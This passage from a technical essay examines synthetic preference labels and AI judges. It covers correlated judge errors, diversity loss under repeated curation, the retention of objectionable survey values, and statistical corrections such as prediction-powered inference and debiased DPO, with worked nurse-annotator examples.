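$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Nine AI judges from seven model families labelled the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. On a set of response pairs with known answers, the panel was worth 2.0 votes. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, so people also share errors, but fewer than the AI judges do.

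All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, the error rate on such pairs would have been about 0.02%. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, and on those a "wrong" answer may only mean that the judges sided with a large minority of people. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

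In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of synthetic labels for e-commerce, a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only 2.6 votes but still did better than any one of them alone. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single judge matched or beat the panel. A developer should therefore compare the panel with its best member, which again requires human labels.

Newer judges have the same problem on questions of quality. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a commercial model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On all seven datasets with graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters. When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, whereas independent errors would have matched 50.3% of the time. The human raters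 had followed different instructions, so some of these errors may come from unstated rating conventions. Even so, a developer who relied on agreement between the judges would have missed this difference from the human ratings.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, shows how circular validation can look like success. The study gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour, then had people and AI judges rate the models' actual replies. On responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Someone who checked the questionnaire against AI judges alone would have thought it worked fairly well. The correlation with the AI judges' ratings remained after controlling for length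 and formatting, and no judge rated models from its own company. With only 25 models and a p-value of 0.04, the difference between the two correlations is only suggestive.

The best reply to these concerns is that a developer can check the judge against people once and then rely on it. *Dynamic and Compositional Inference-Time Personality Control via Activation Vector Algebra* (2026), which is also about a system called PERSONA, takes this approach. Its AI judge's scores for personality traits had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts. This is good evidence that the judge can recognize a trait such as extraversion in text. Recognizing a trait is easier than knowing what a group of strangers would prefer, and three experts are too few to show whether the judge can do that.

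Kirk and colleagues used a more demanding check in PRISM-X, where each simulated user had a real counterpart. In one version, the simulated user read that person's conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them, so mistakes about what the person would ask could also affect the ranking. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that personalization research should generally start from real conversations and end with human judges, because benchmarks built on synthetic users may overstate what systems can do.

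### Repeated training on selected outputs

Models trained on synthetic preferences then write responses and labels for later models. Even if each round changes little, the changes add up. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version of this loop. In each round, the model writes many candidate responses, and a reward function selects one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where *r* is the response's score. The model then learns to imitate the selected responses.

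Selection of this kind reweights the model's outputs. If $p_t(x)$ is the probability of response *x* in round *t*, and there are many candidates, then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\, \frac{e^{r(x)}}{Z}$$

where Z is the current average of $e^{r}$ over the model's outputs. A response with an above-average $e^{r}$ becomes more common and the rest become rarer. With a single fixed reward, the odds between two responses change by the same factor every round, so the model ends up producing only the responses with the highest score.

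Falahati and colleagues then let two reward functions take turns at random. The first makes the selection with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*. If $g_1(x)$ and $g_2(x)$ are the factors by which each reward alone would multiply the probability of *x*, then

$$\frac{p_{t+1}(x)}{p_t(x)} = q\,g_1(x) + (1-q)\,g_2(x), \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{e^{r_i(x)}}{Z_i}$$

The averages $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ protect the rarer kind of response. If the responses that the first reward favours become scarce, $Z_1$ falls, and each remaining one gets a bigger boost whenever selection uses the first reward.

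In the earlier example, group A prefers the short answer with probability 0.9, group B prefers it with probability 0.2, and A makes up 60% of the annotators, so the pooled rate is 0.62. The table shows how often the model gives the short answer under each formula if it starts at 50%.

| Rounds | One pooled reward | A separate reward for each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 92% | 73% |
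| 10 | 99% | 75% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 75% |

Ten rounds with the pooled reward have the same effect as training once with β at 0.1. With separate rewards, the model settles at 75%, so it still gives both answers, but the share is higher than A's 60%. The difference comes from leakage, Falahati and colleagues' term for the credit each group's reward gives to the other group's preferred answer. Members of B choose the short answer 20% of the time, more often than members of A choose the long one. As leakage disappears, the model's share approaches *q*.

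Leakage can also eliminate a minority's preference. If A made up 80% of the annotators in this example, the long answer would eventually disappear, even though the other 20% prefer it.

The general proof requires that the two rewards favour separate sets of responses, that the model initially produces some responses from each set, and that all other responses become less likely in every round. If the two sets of favoured responses are too similar, the model can converge to a compromise between them. The proof also assumes that each new model reproduces the selected responses exactly, which does not happen in real training.

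Diversity proved more fragile in the experiments than the ideal case suggests. Falahati and colleagues retrained an image generator on its own pictures, using two rewards that favoured different kinds of object. They measured the variety of its output by entropy, which is 0 if every picture shows the same kind of object and 2.30 if all ten kinds are equally common. The final entropy was 1.10 with *q* at 0.5, but 0.04 with *q* at 0.3. A 30:70 split between two kinds would give 0.61, so the less frequent preference had almost disappeared. Five equally frequent preferences gave 1.69. In a test with GPT-2, rewards for two different answer lengths kept the lengths varied, and more so when the targets were further apart.

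This is a reason for developers who reuse synthetic data over several generations of a model to keep a separate reward for each group and measure each group's share after every round. Small groups may need more than their proportional share of the selections to remain in the data. The theory does not establish whether the rewards are right, so if the reward for nurses contains GPT-4's mistake about reassurance, the loop will preserve that mistake.

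### Accurate data with unacceptable values

PLURAL preserves the values expressed in its survey. If a respondent said that bribery is justifiable, or that men should have more right to a job than women, the pipeline generates responses that argue for that view and labels them as preferred. Agarwal and colleagues write that they do not impose their own values on the dataset, and they leave others to decide how a model should handle controversial values.

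There are good reasons to keep objectionable answers. Removing them would misreport what people said and let a few researchers at an American university decide which Zimbabwean or Japanese opinions count. A later user can delete records but can't recover ones that were never written. Some uses, such as simulating how a population would respond to an anti-corruption campaign, also need these answers.

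The argument against having a chatbot follow such data is that its answers often harm people other than the user. If an employer asks whether to hire a man or a better-qualified woman, the chatbot gives an answer that suits the employer's values, and the woman is not hired. She may come from the same country and belong to the large minority that disagrees with those values. A national average gives her preferences some weight but does not protect her from this harm.

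Shirali and colleagues and Coyne both draw the boundary by subject, using a shared standard or democratic input for matters such as safety or disputed elections. Another approach is to separate reporting a view from acting on it. A chatbot can accurately tell a user that many people in the country think men should have priority for jobs, without recommending that anyone hire that way. A model can't learn this distinction from PLURAL, because both responses in every pair take a side.

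Agarwal and colleagues suggest that built-in safety norms kept the models' scores on gender egalitarianism from moving, which is plausible but untested. Scores on humane orientation, which concerns kindness and generosity, moved further from the countries' real scores, and safety norms probably don't explain that. Using the same data to train a model that has had no safety training would help settle the question.

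If the explanation is right, the company that made the original model has already overruled some of the survey answers, with no record of which ones or why. I would not want a developer to rely on this, even when the result is welcome. It is better to write down the exceptions, with reasons, and apply them equally to every group, including the developer's own.

### Losing the power to object

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that considered replacing human participants with models. Fourteen of the 16 mentioned speed, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned more diverse data, and six mentioned protecting people from harm. The 16 included Constitutional AI, for which Bai and colleagues argued that using models would spare people the unpleasant work of tricking chatbots into harmful replies.

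Agnew and colleagues accept that better models could remove some obstacles to replacing people. One is value lock-in, where a model reflects public opinion as it was when the model was trained. A model trained before 2018 would not have predicted how social media users' worries about privacy changed in March of that year. Newer training data can fix this until opinions change again.

Their main objection would hold even for a perfectly accurate model. They want participation to represent and respond to people's interests, and to give people some power over the result. A human participant can withhold data, drop out, complain, or report an unethical project to a regulator or a journalist. When a model replaces that person, the developer gains control over some of these decisions and others disappear. For example, replacing a nurse with a model removes her chance to refuse to label data for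 a chatbot that her hospital plans to use to cut staff.

This argument is weaker when the people being replaced had little power. A crowdworker who chooses between two answers for an unnamed client does not set the agenda either, and Agnew and colleagues criticize participation that amounts to mere presence. But the crowdworker can still quit, or write in a comment box that both answers are insulting. Developers can also ask people about their choices. If they ask a nurse why she rejected an answer, they may learn that the question made no sense on her ward.

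Supporters of simulation reply that it can include people whom ordinary data collection misses. PLURAL partly supports this. Its creators could not recruit enough evaluators in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but they could draw on earlier survey interviews with people there and use simulation to extend those answers to situations the survey never covered. The argument is weaker for people whom no survey has reached, because simulation then relies only on the model's assumptions, which tend to flatten and stereotype minorities, and there are no real answers to check them against.

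People can also be included in this way without agreeing to it. In PLURAL, a Brazilian woman's survey answers became advice against joining a strike, but she never saw the factory scenario. She can't say that the model misunderstood her or that she has since changed her mind.

Agnew and colleagues suggest asking the people being replaced whether they want to hand over their role. If they do, they should help set the project's aims, monitor whether their substitutes represent them, and have a way to seek redress. For the nurses' chatbot, a panel of nurses could review a sample of the synthetic labels every few months, with the authority to overturn labels, withdraw a persona or stop the project. The panel would need to see cases where the synthetic nurses all agree, because checking only disagreements would miss mistakes they all make.

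## How can a small set of human judgements correct a large synthetic set?

A panel of nurses can overturn individual labels, but it can't read 100,000 of them. In statistical correction, the developer has people and the AI judge label the same few hundred response pairs, measures the average difference between their labels, and removes that difference from the whole synthetic set. How much this helps depends on how often the judge and the people disagree, and on which people supply the judgements.

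### Volume does not remove bias

Suppose care-home nurses prefer the longer of two answers in 40% of comparisons, but a synthetic annotator playing a care-home nurse picks it in 55%. With 100,000 synthetic labels, the 55% estimate has a standard error of only 0.16 percentage points, but it is 15 points too high and wrongly suggests that nurses usually prefer the longer answer.

The average of 11 independent judgements by nurses is already more accurate than this estimate, by the squared-error comparison used earlier for polls. Amin and colleagues likewise expect a model to have the advantage only while human labels are very scarce.

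### Prediction-powered correction

The judge first labels all *N* pairs in the synthetic set. The developer then draws *n* pairs at random from the same set and has care-home nurses label them too. Let $\hat z$ be 1 if the judge picks the longer answer and 0 if not, and let $z$ be the same for the nurse. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat z_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat z_j - z_j)$$

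If the judge picks the longer answer in 220 of 400 shared pairs and the nurses pick it in 160, the average difference is 0.15. Subtracting this from the judge's rate of 0.55 gives a corrected rate of 0.40. Statisticians now call this method prediction-powered inference, although Xia and colleagues trace the idea to survey sampling in the 1970s. It doesn't require knowing why the judge is wrong, but the shared pairs have to resemble the rest of the set. A developer who gives nurses only the easy pairs will measure the wrong difference.

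Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the precision of this estimate for yes-or-no labels. If *p* is the judge's rate, *d* the share of pairs on which judge and nurse disagree, and *b* the judge's bias, then

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d - b^2}{n}$$

With 100,000 synthetic labels the first term is negligible, so the human labels determine almost all of the precision.

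A refinement multiplies the judge's labels by a weight λ in both parts of the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives the full correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the judge is, and that with a well-chosen λ it is at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone. The table shows standard errors for the nurses' example, leaving out the negligible term.

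| Human labels | Disagreement | Human labels alone | Full correction | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25% | 0.0245 | 0.0238 | 0.0207 |
| 400 | 15%, all in one direction | 0.0245 | 0.0179 | 0.0165 |
| 50 | 25% | 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.059 |

In the first row, full correction with 100,000 synthetic labels helps about as much as 22 extra human labels. In the second row, the judge picks the longer answer whenever a nurse does, and also in another 15% of pairs. Full correction there helps about as much as 350 extra human labels. Errors that always go the same way are easy to subtract, while scattered errors still add noise even though they cancel in the average.

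An older method from medical testing estimates how often the judge errs in each direction, then solves for the true rate. Chen and colleagues proved that this method is always less precise than full correction when both samples are large. By their formula, its standard error in the first row would be 0.039, much larger than the standard error from ignoring the judge.

### How good does the judge have to be?

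*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's labels and people's, which makes each human label worth about 1.5 labels. For yes-or-no labels, that minimum corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6. In the nurses' example, the squared correlation is 0.28 with 25% disagreement and 0.55 with 15%.

Real judges can fall well short of this on preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. If the judge and the people each pick the first response half the time, full correction with 400 human labels would have a standard error of 0.028, worse than the 0.025 from the human labels alone. The best λ would lower it to 0.023, about what 460 human labels alone would give.

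In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested the correction on one question from an American nutrition survey and two from Pew polls. Four ways of simulating the answers with small models gave averages that were off by between 35% and 86%. With 100 human answers and a tuned λ, the correction reduced these errors to between 3% and 5%.

The accuracy of the corrected estimates came mostly from the 100 people's answers. The tuned λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3 on the three questions, so the models' answers had little influence on the estimates. They increased the effective sample size by at most 14%. Using them at full weight made the estimates much less precise than estimates from the human answers alone.

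### Each group needs its own labels

A budget of 400 labels spread over eight groups leaves 50 for each. The standard error for care-home nurses is then 0.067 with full correction, so a 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about 0.27 to 0.53. That range includes 0.5, so the developer can't tell which answer the nurses prefer. To recover a standard error of 0.0238 in every group, the developer would need 400 labels from each, or 3,200 in total.

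Labels from one group can't replace labels from another, because the judge may be wrong about each group in a different way. Suppose it overstates care-home nurses' preference for longer answers by 0.15 and understates hospital nurses' preference by 0.05. If half the labels come from each group, a single pooled correction subtracts 0.05 from both estimates. The care-home estimate is then still 0.10 too high, and the hospital estimate is 0.10 too low, twice its original error.

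Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction to a model fine-tuned on the nutrition survey. The error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%.

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, estimate each group's average separately and collect more human labels from groups the AI judge predicts badly. They first collect a random batch of labels and use it to train a small model that predicts the AI judge's squared error from an annotator's demographics. Later batches favour annotators for whom the predicted error is large. They weight each label in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the extra labels don't distort the estimate.

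The main test used ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, with a budget of 200 human labels. For annotators aged 50 and over, GPT-5.2 prompted with a persona missed the group's average by 28.4 percentage points. Correction with randomly chosen labels reduced the error to 5.6 points, and targeted labels reduced it only slightly further, to 5.2. For the youngest group, though, targeting raised the error from 2.4 to 7.3 points, and the average error over three age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend targeting only for developers who care most about the hardest groups.

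### Correcting the training loss

A corrected rate shows how often nurses prefer the longer answer overall, but it doesn't identify which of the 100,000 labels are wrong. Xia and colleagues therefore apply the correction to the training loss. Let $\ell(\hat z)$ be the DPO loss on a pair with the judge's label and $\ell(z)$ the loss on the same pair with a person's label. Their method, debiased DPO, minimizes

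$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big(\ell_j(\hat z_j) - \ell_j(z_j)\big)$$

The first sum covers the synthetic pairs, and the second covers the human-labelled pairs, which the judge also labels. If all the weights $w_j$ are 1 and every pair offers the same short and long answers, this is equivalent to training on a soft label of 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40.

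When the judge and the person agree, their losses are equal and the pair drops out of the correction. When they disagree, let *u* be the number inside DPO's logistic function, measured in favour of the person's choice. The difference between the losses is then

$$-\log\sigma(-u) + \log\sigma(u) = u$$

so the correction lowers the total loss by $w_j u / n$. Training therefore pushes the model towards the person's choice. In ordinary DPO this push weakens as *u* grows, but here it stays constant, so a flexible model could keep lowering the loss by memorizing a few disputed pairs. Xia and colleagues assume bounded rewards in their proof and made only one pass through the data in their experiments.

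The weight deals with human-labelled pairs whose responses came from a different source. A developer may, for example, take human comparisons from an existing dataset and generate the synthetic pairs with a new model. If $\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{H}}$ are the probabilities of a response under the two sources, then

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{H}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{H}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

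If each response in a pair is twice as likely under the new model as in the old dataset, the pair counts four times. The correction therefore depends most on the judge's errors on responses like those in the synthetic set. When the source of the old responses is unknown, a classifier trained to distinguish old responses from new ones can estimate the likelihood ratio. Xia and colleagues split the data in half, trained a classifier on each half, and used each classifier to score only the other half.

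### A correction without Bradley-Terry

The second method, debiased identity preference optimization or DIPO, does without the Bradley-Terry model. It maximizes the probability that people prefer the trained model's responses to the reference model's, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. At each step, both models write new responses and the judge estimates the trained model's win rate, $\hat P_{\mathrm{AI}}$. The corrected win rate is

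$$\hat P = \hat P_{\mathrm{AI}} - \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat z_j - z_j)(a_j - b_j)$$

Here $a_j$ measures how likely the trained model is to write the first response of human-labelled pair *j* and the reference model to write the second, relative to how likely the source of the human data is to produce the same two responses. The number $b_j$ measures the same with the responses swapped. If the judge wrongly prefers long responses and the trained model has started to write them, $a_j$ and $b_j$ differ on the pairs where the judge made that mistake, and the correction lowers the win rate. DIPO needs more resources than debiased DPO because it uses new responses and judgements throughout training.

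A variant, DIPO+, adds a term that uses only the human labels. At its default setting, this term doubles the emphasis on winning relative to the penalty. Xia and colleagues point out that comparisons between DIPO+ and other methods therefore also reflect a weaker restraint on the model.

### What the proofs assume

Both methods assume that the synthetic and human-labelled sets have the same mix of prompts, and that any response that could occur in the synthetic pairs could also occur in the human ones. No weight can correct errors on a kind of response that people never judged. Debiased DPO also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the model being trained is flexible enough to represent the true scores.

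Under some further technical conditions, the reward lost by debiased DPO compared with the ideal model is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w \rVert$$

where *v* measures the complexity of the model, ν is the rate at which judge and people disagree, and the last factor is the error in the estimated weights. Halving the disagreement rate shrinks the second term as much as doubling the human labels. For DIPO, Xia and colleagues proved that a version of the win-rate estimate is as precise as possible for a fixed model, provided that the judge's probabilities approach people's. That result doesn't cover the training itself.

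### Experiments with deliberately biased judges

Xia and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks with small language models, using a judge with a different fault for each task. For film reviews, the judge picked the first response when the two scored similarly. For summaries, it favoured the longer one, and for chatbot replies, it favoured text to which its own model assigned high probability. The judges agreed with the reliable labels on 63% to 67% of pairs. Reliable labels made up 20% of the data in the main tests.

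The table gives win rates in percent. Reviews are compared with those from the model before preference training, and summaries and replies are compared with responses from the original dataset. "Mixed labels" means ordinary training on the biased and reliable labels together, and IPO is the uncorrected version of DIPO.

| Training method | Reviews | Summaries | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, mixed labels | 83.1 | 71.8 | 57.0 |
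| Debiased DPO | 86.8 | 74.6 | 59.7 |
| DPO, all labels reliable | 89.9 | 81.6 | 64.5 |
| IPO, mixed labels | 70.2 | 65.6 | 58.8 |
| DIPO | 73.5 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
| DIPO+ | 86.8 | 75.8 | 62.7 |
| IPO, all labels reliable | 89.5 | 78.3 | 63.6 |

Debiased DPO closed between 29% and 55% of the performance gap between training on mixed labels and training on fully reliable ones. On summaries, it won 73.4% of comparisons when 10% of the labels were reliable, while ordinary DPO won 72.5% when 30% were. Debiased DPO improved with each increase in the share of reliable labels from 5% to 30%, but DIPO did worse at 30% than at 20%.

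The density-ratio weights mattered little. Setting them all to 1 lowered debiased DPO's win rate on summaries from 74.6% to 74.0%, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers had limited the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, so this is little evidence about how much weighting matters for data from very different sources.

Each result comes from one training run, and the margins of error account only for the choice of test prompts. The comparison shows that correcting biased labels works better than mixing them in uncorrected. However, it doesn't include a model trained on the reliable 20% alone, so it can't show whether adding the corrected labels works better than leaving them out.

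### The correction follows whoever supplied the labels

These experiments used no human labels. The reliable labels came from a sentiment model for reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for summaries and replies. Haiku also judged the win rates for those two tasks. The experiments illustrate how the correction moves a model towards the source of the reliable labels. On summaries, DIPO raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% when Haiku was the judge. With GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in training, the win rate fell from 67.7% to 67.0%. Debiased DPO improved the win rate with both judges, by 2.8 points with Haiku and 2.2 with GPT-6 Luna.

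Human labels work the same way. If the developer recruits hospital nurses to correct the data for care-home nurses, and hospital nurses prefer the longer answer 62% of the time, the correction will move the estimate from 0.55 to 0.62, further from the care-home nurses' true rate of 0.40. The developer can't detect this error from the calculation. The density-ratio weight doesn't correct it because it compares responses, not people.

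The human labels therefore have to come from the target population. If one kind of nurse is overrepresented among the volunteers, the developer can multiply each label in the correction by a survey weight, though this reduces the effective sample size, as weighting usually does.

The number of people matters as well as the number of labels. Suppose eight nurses label 50 pairs each, and the correlation between the judge's errors on any one nurse's labels is 0.1 because of that nurse's particular tastes. The 400 labels are then equivalent to only 68 independent ones, by the formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges. Forty nurses labelling ten pairs each would supply the equivalent of 211.

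### Testing a synthetic annotator before use

The first test needs only pairs that both the synthetic annotator and members of the group have labelled. The average difference between their labels estimates the annotator's bias, and the rate of disagreement indicates how many human labels the annotator could save. With 100 pairs and 25% disagreement, the estimated bias has a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to detect a bias of 0.15 but not one of 0.05. Repeating the test without the persona shows whether the persona helps.

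A developer may also ask whether the model annotator could replace one of the people. AltRA-Test (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests this. It suits preference data because different people can label different items, whereas two earlier tests required the same people to label everything. It needs about 100 items with at least three human labels each. For each item, it draws three human labels and replaces one with the model's label. It then compares agreement among the three labels before and after the swap, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

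The test allows the model to lower agreement slightly. The default margin is 10% of the human disagreement (1 − alpha), so if the human alpha is 0.30, the margin is 0.07 and the alpha of the mixed groups can fall to 0.23. To allow for chance, the test repeats the comparison on several hundred random resamples of the items. The model passes if it stays within the margin in at least 95% of them.

In simulations with known correct answers, models that were less error-prone than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. More error-prone models passed less than 5% of the time. Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and in 95 when each could use its best prompt. The second count is somewhat inflated because trying several prompts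 on the same items gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

A judge may pass the test while reflecting only the larger group in a target population. Omar and colleagues simulated ten annotators split between two groups with different views, in ratios from 9:1 to 5:5. A judge that followed only the larger group passed at high rates, even when it was somewhat more error-prone than the annotators. One that followed only the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even when it was less error-prone. This happens because passing depends on agreement with the pool of annotators, most of whom belong to the larger group.

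The remedy is to run the test within each group, drawing all three human labels from that group's members. Omar and colleagues did this with DICES-350, a dataset of 350 conversations that 123 people rated for safety. Four models passed on the whole pool, but only Gemma-3-12B also passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx annotators and in two other groups.

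All of these failures were narrow. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of 13 independent tests would pass them all only about half the time. This calculation is rough because the groups overlap, but a narrow failure in one group is a reason to collect more labels from that group before rejecting the model.

AltRA-Test is harder to use with preference data because people often agree so little about which response is better that alpha falls below 0.2, the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once alpha fell below 0.1. Another difficulty is that a judge also passes if it increases agreement, so one that always gives the majority's choice may pass.

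A stricter version also fails judges that increase agreement too much, but it needs far more data. With 300 items, it passed only about half of the simulated judges that were exactly as error-prone as the people. Comparing the judge's rates with the group's is a check that needs less data.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose the developer of the nurses' chatbot can afford 4,000 human labels and, as before, 60% of the nurses work in hospitals, 25% in clinics and 15% in care homes. The first 900 labels, 300 per group, should go to a final test, with nurses and prompts that aren't used for anything else. Reserving these labels at the start removes the temptation to use them for training.

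Another 900 labels can test the synthetic annotators, with three nurses from each group judging 100 pairs. These labels also show where the synthetic annotators are weak. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes the inability to know this beforehand as a cold-start problem. A model may accurately predict who would pay extra for an oat-milk latte but not who would support a ban on gas stoves, and its answers alone don't reveal the difference. If the synthetic annotator for a group adds almost nothing to the human labels, the developer should use the human labels alone.

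The remaining 2,200 labels go to the correction. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) shows that the uncertainty depends on the part of people's answers that the model's weighted predictions don't explain. For full correction, this is *d* − *b*² from the formula above. To estimate every group equally well, the developer gives each group labels in proportion to its unexplained part. The table uses invented error rates to compare this allocation with one based on population share.

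| | Hospitals | Clinics | Care homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the judge | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Judge's bias, in points | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Labels by population share | 1,320 | 550 | 330 |
| Standard error, in points | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Labels for equal precision | 648 | 721 | 831 |
| Standard error, in points | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Equal precision raises the standard error of the estimate for all nurses together from 0.9 to 1.1 points. That small loss of precision is acceptable if the chatbot will adapt to each workplace. If it will give every nurse the same answers, dividing the labels by population share is better. A developer who chooses equal precision but trains one model on all the labels has to reweight the groups to their population shares.

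Within each group, the developer should draw prompts at random in proportion to real use, and spread the labels over many nurses and prompts. It can collect extra labels on topics where mistakes are especially harmful, as long as it gives those labels less weight afterwards.

Some labels could instead be used to fine-tune the judge, which reduces its disagreement with humans before the correction. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between the two uses, the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) uses each label in only one stage. If a label were used in both, the judge would look too accurate on answers it had already learned, and the correction would be too small.

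The developer should be able to use the 900 reserved labels to answer the question that the experiments by Xia and colleagues left open. The developer trains one model on the corrected synthetic data and another on the human labels alone, then has the reserved nurses choose between the two models' answers. With 300 comparisons per group, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the test can detect a gain of 10 points but not one of 3. If the nurses show no preference for the first model, the developer does not yet have a good reason to include the synthetic labels in the training data.
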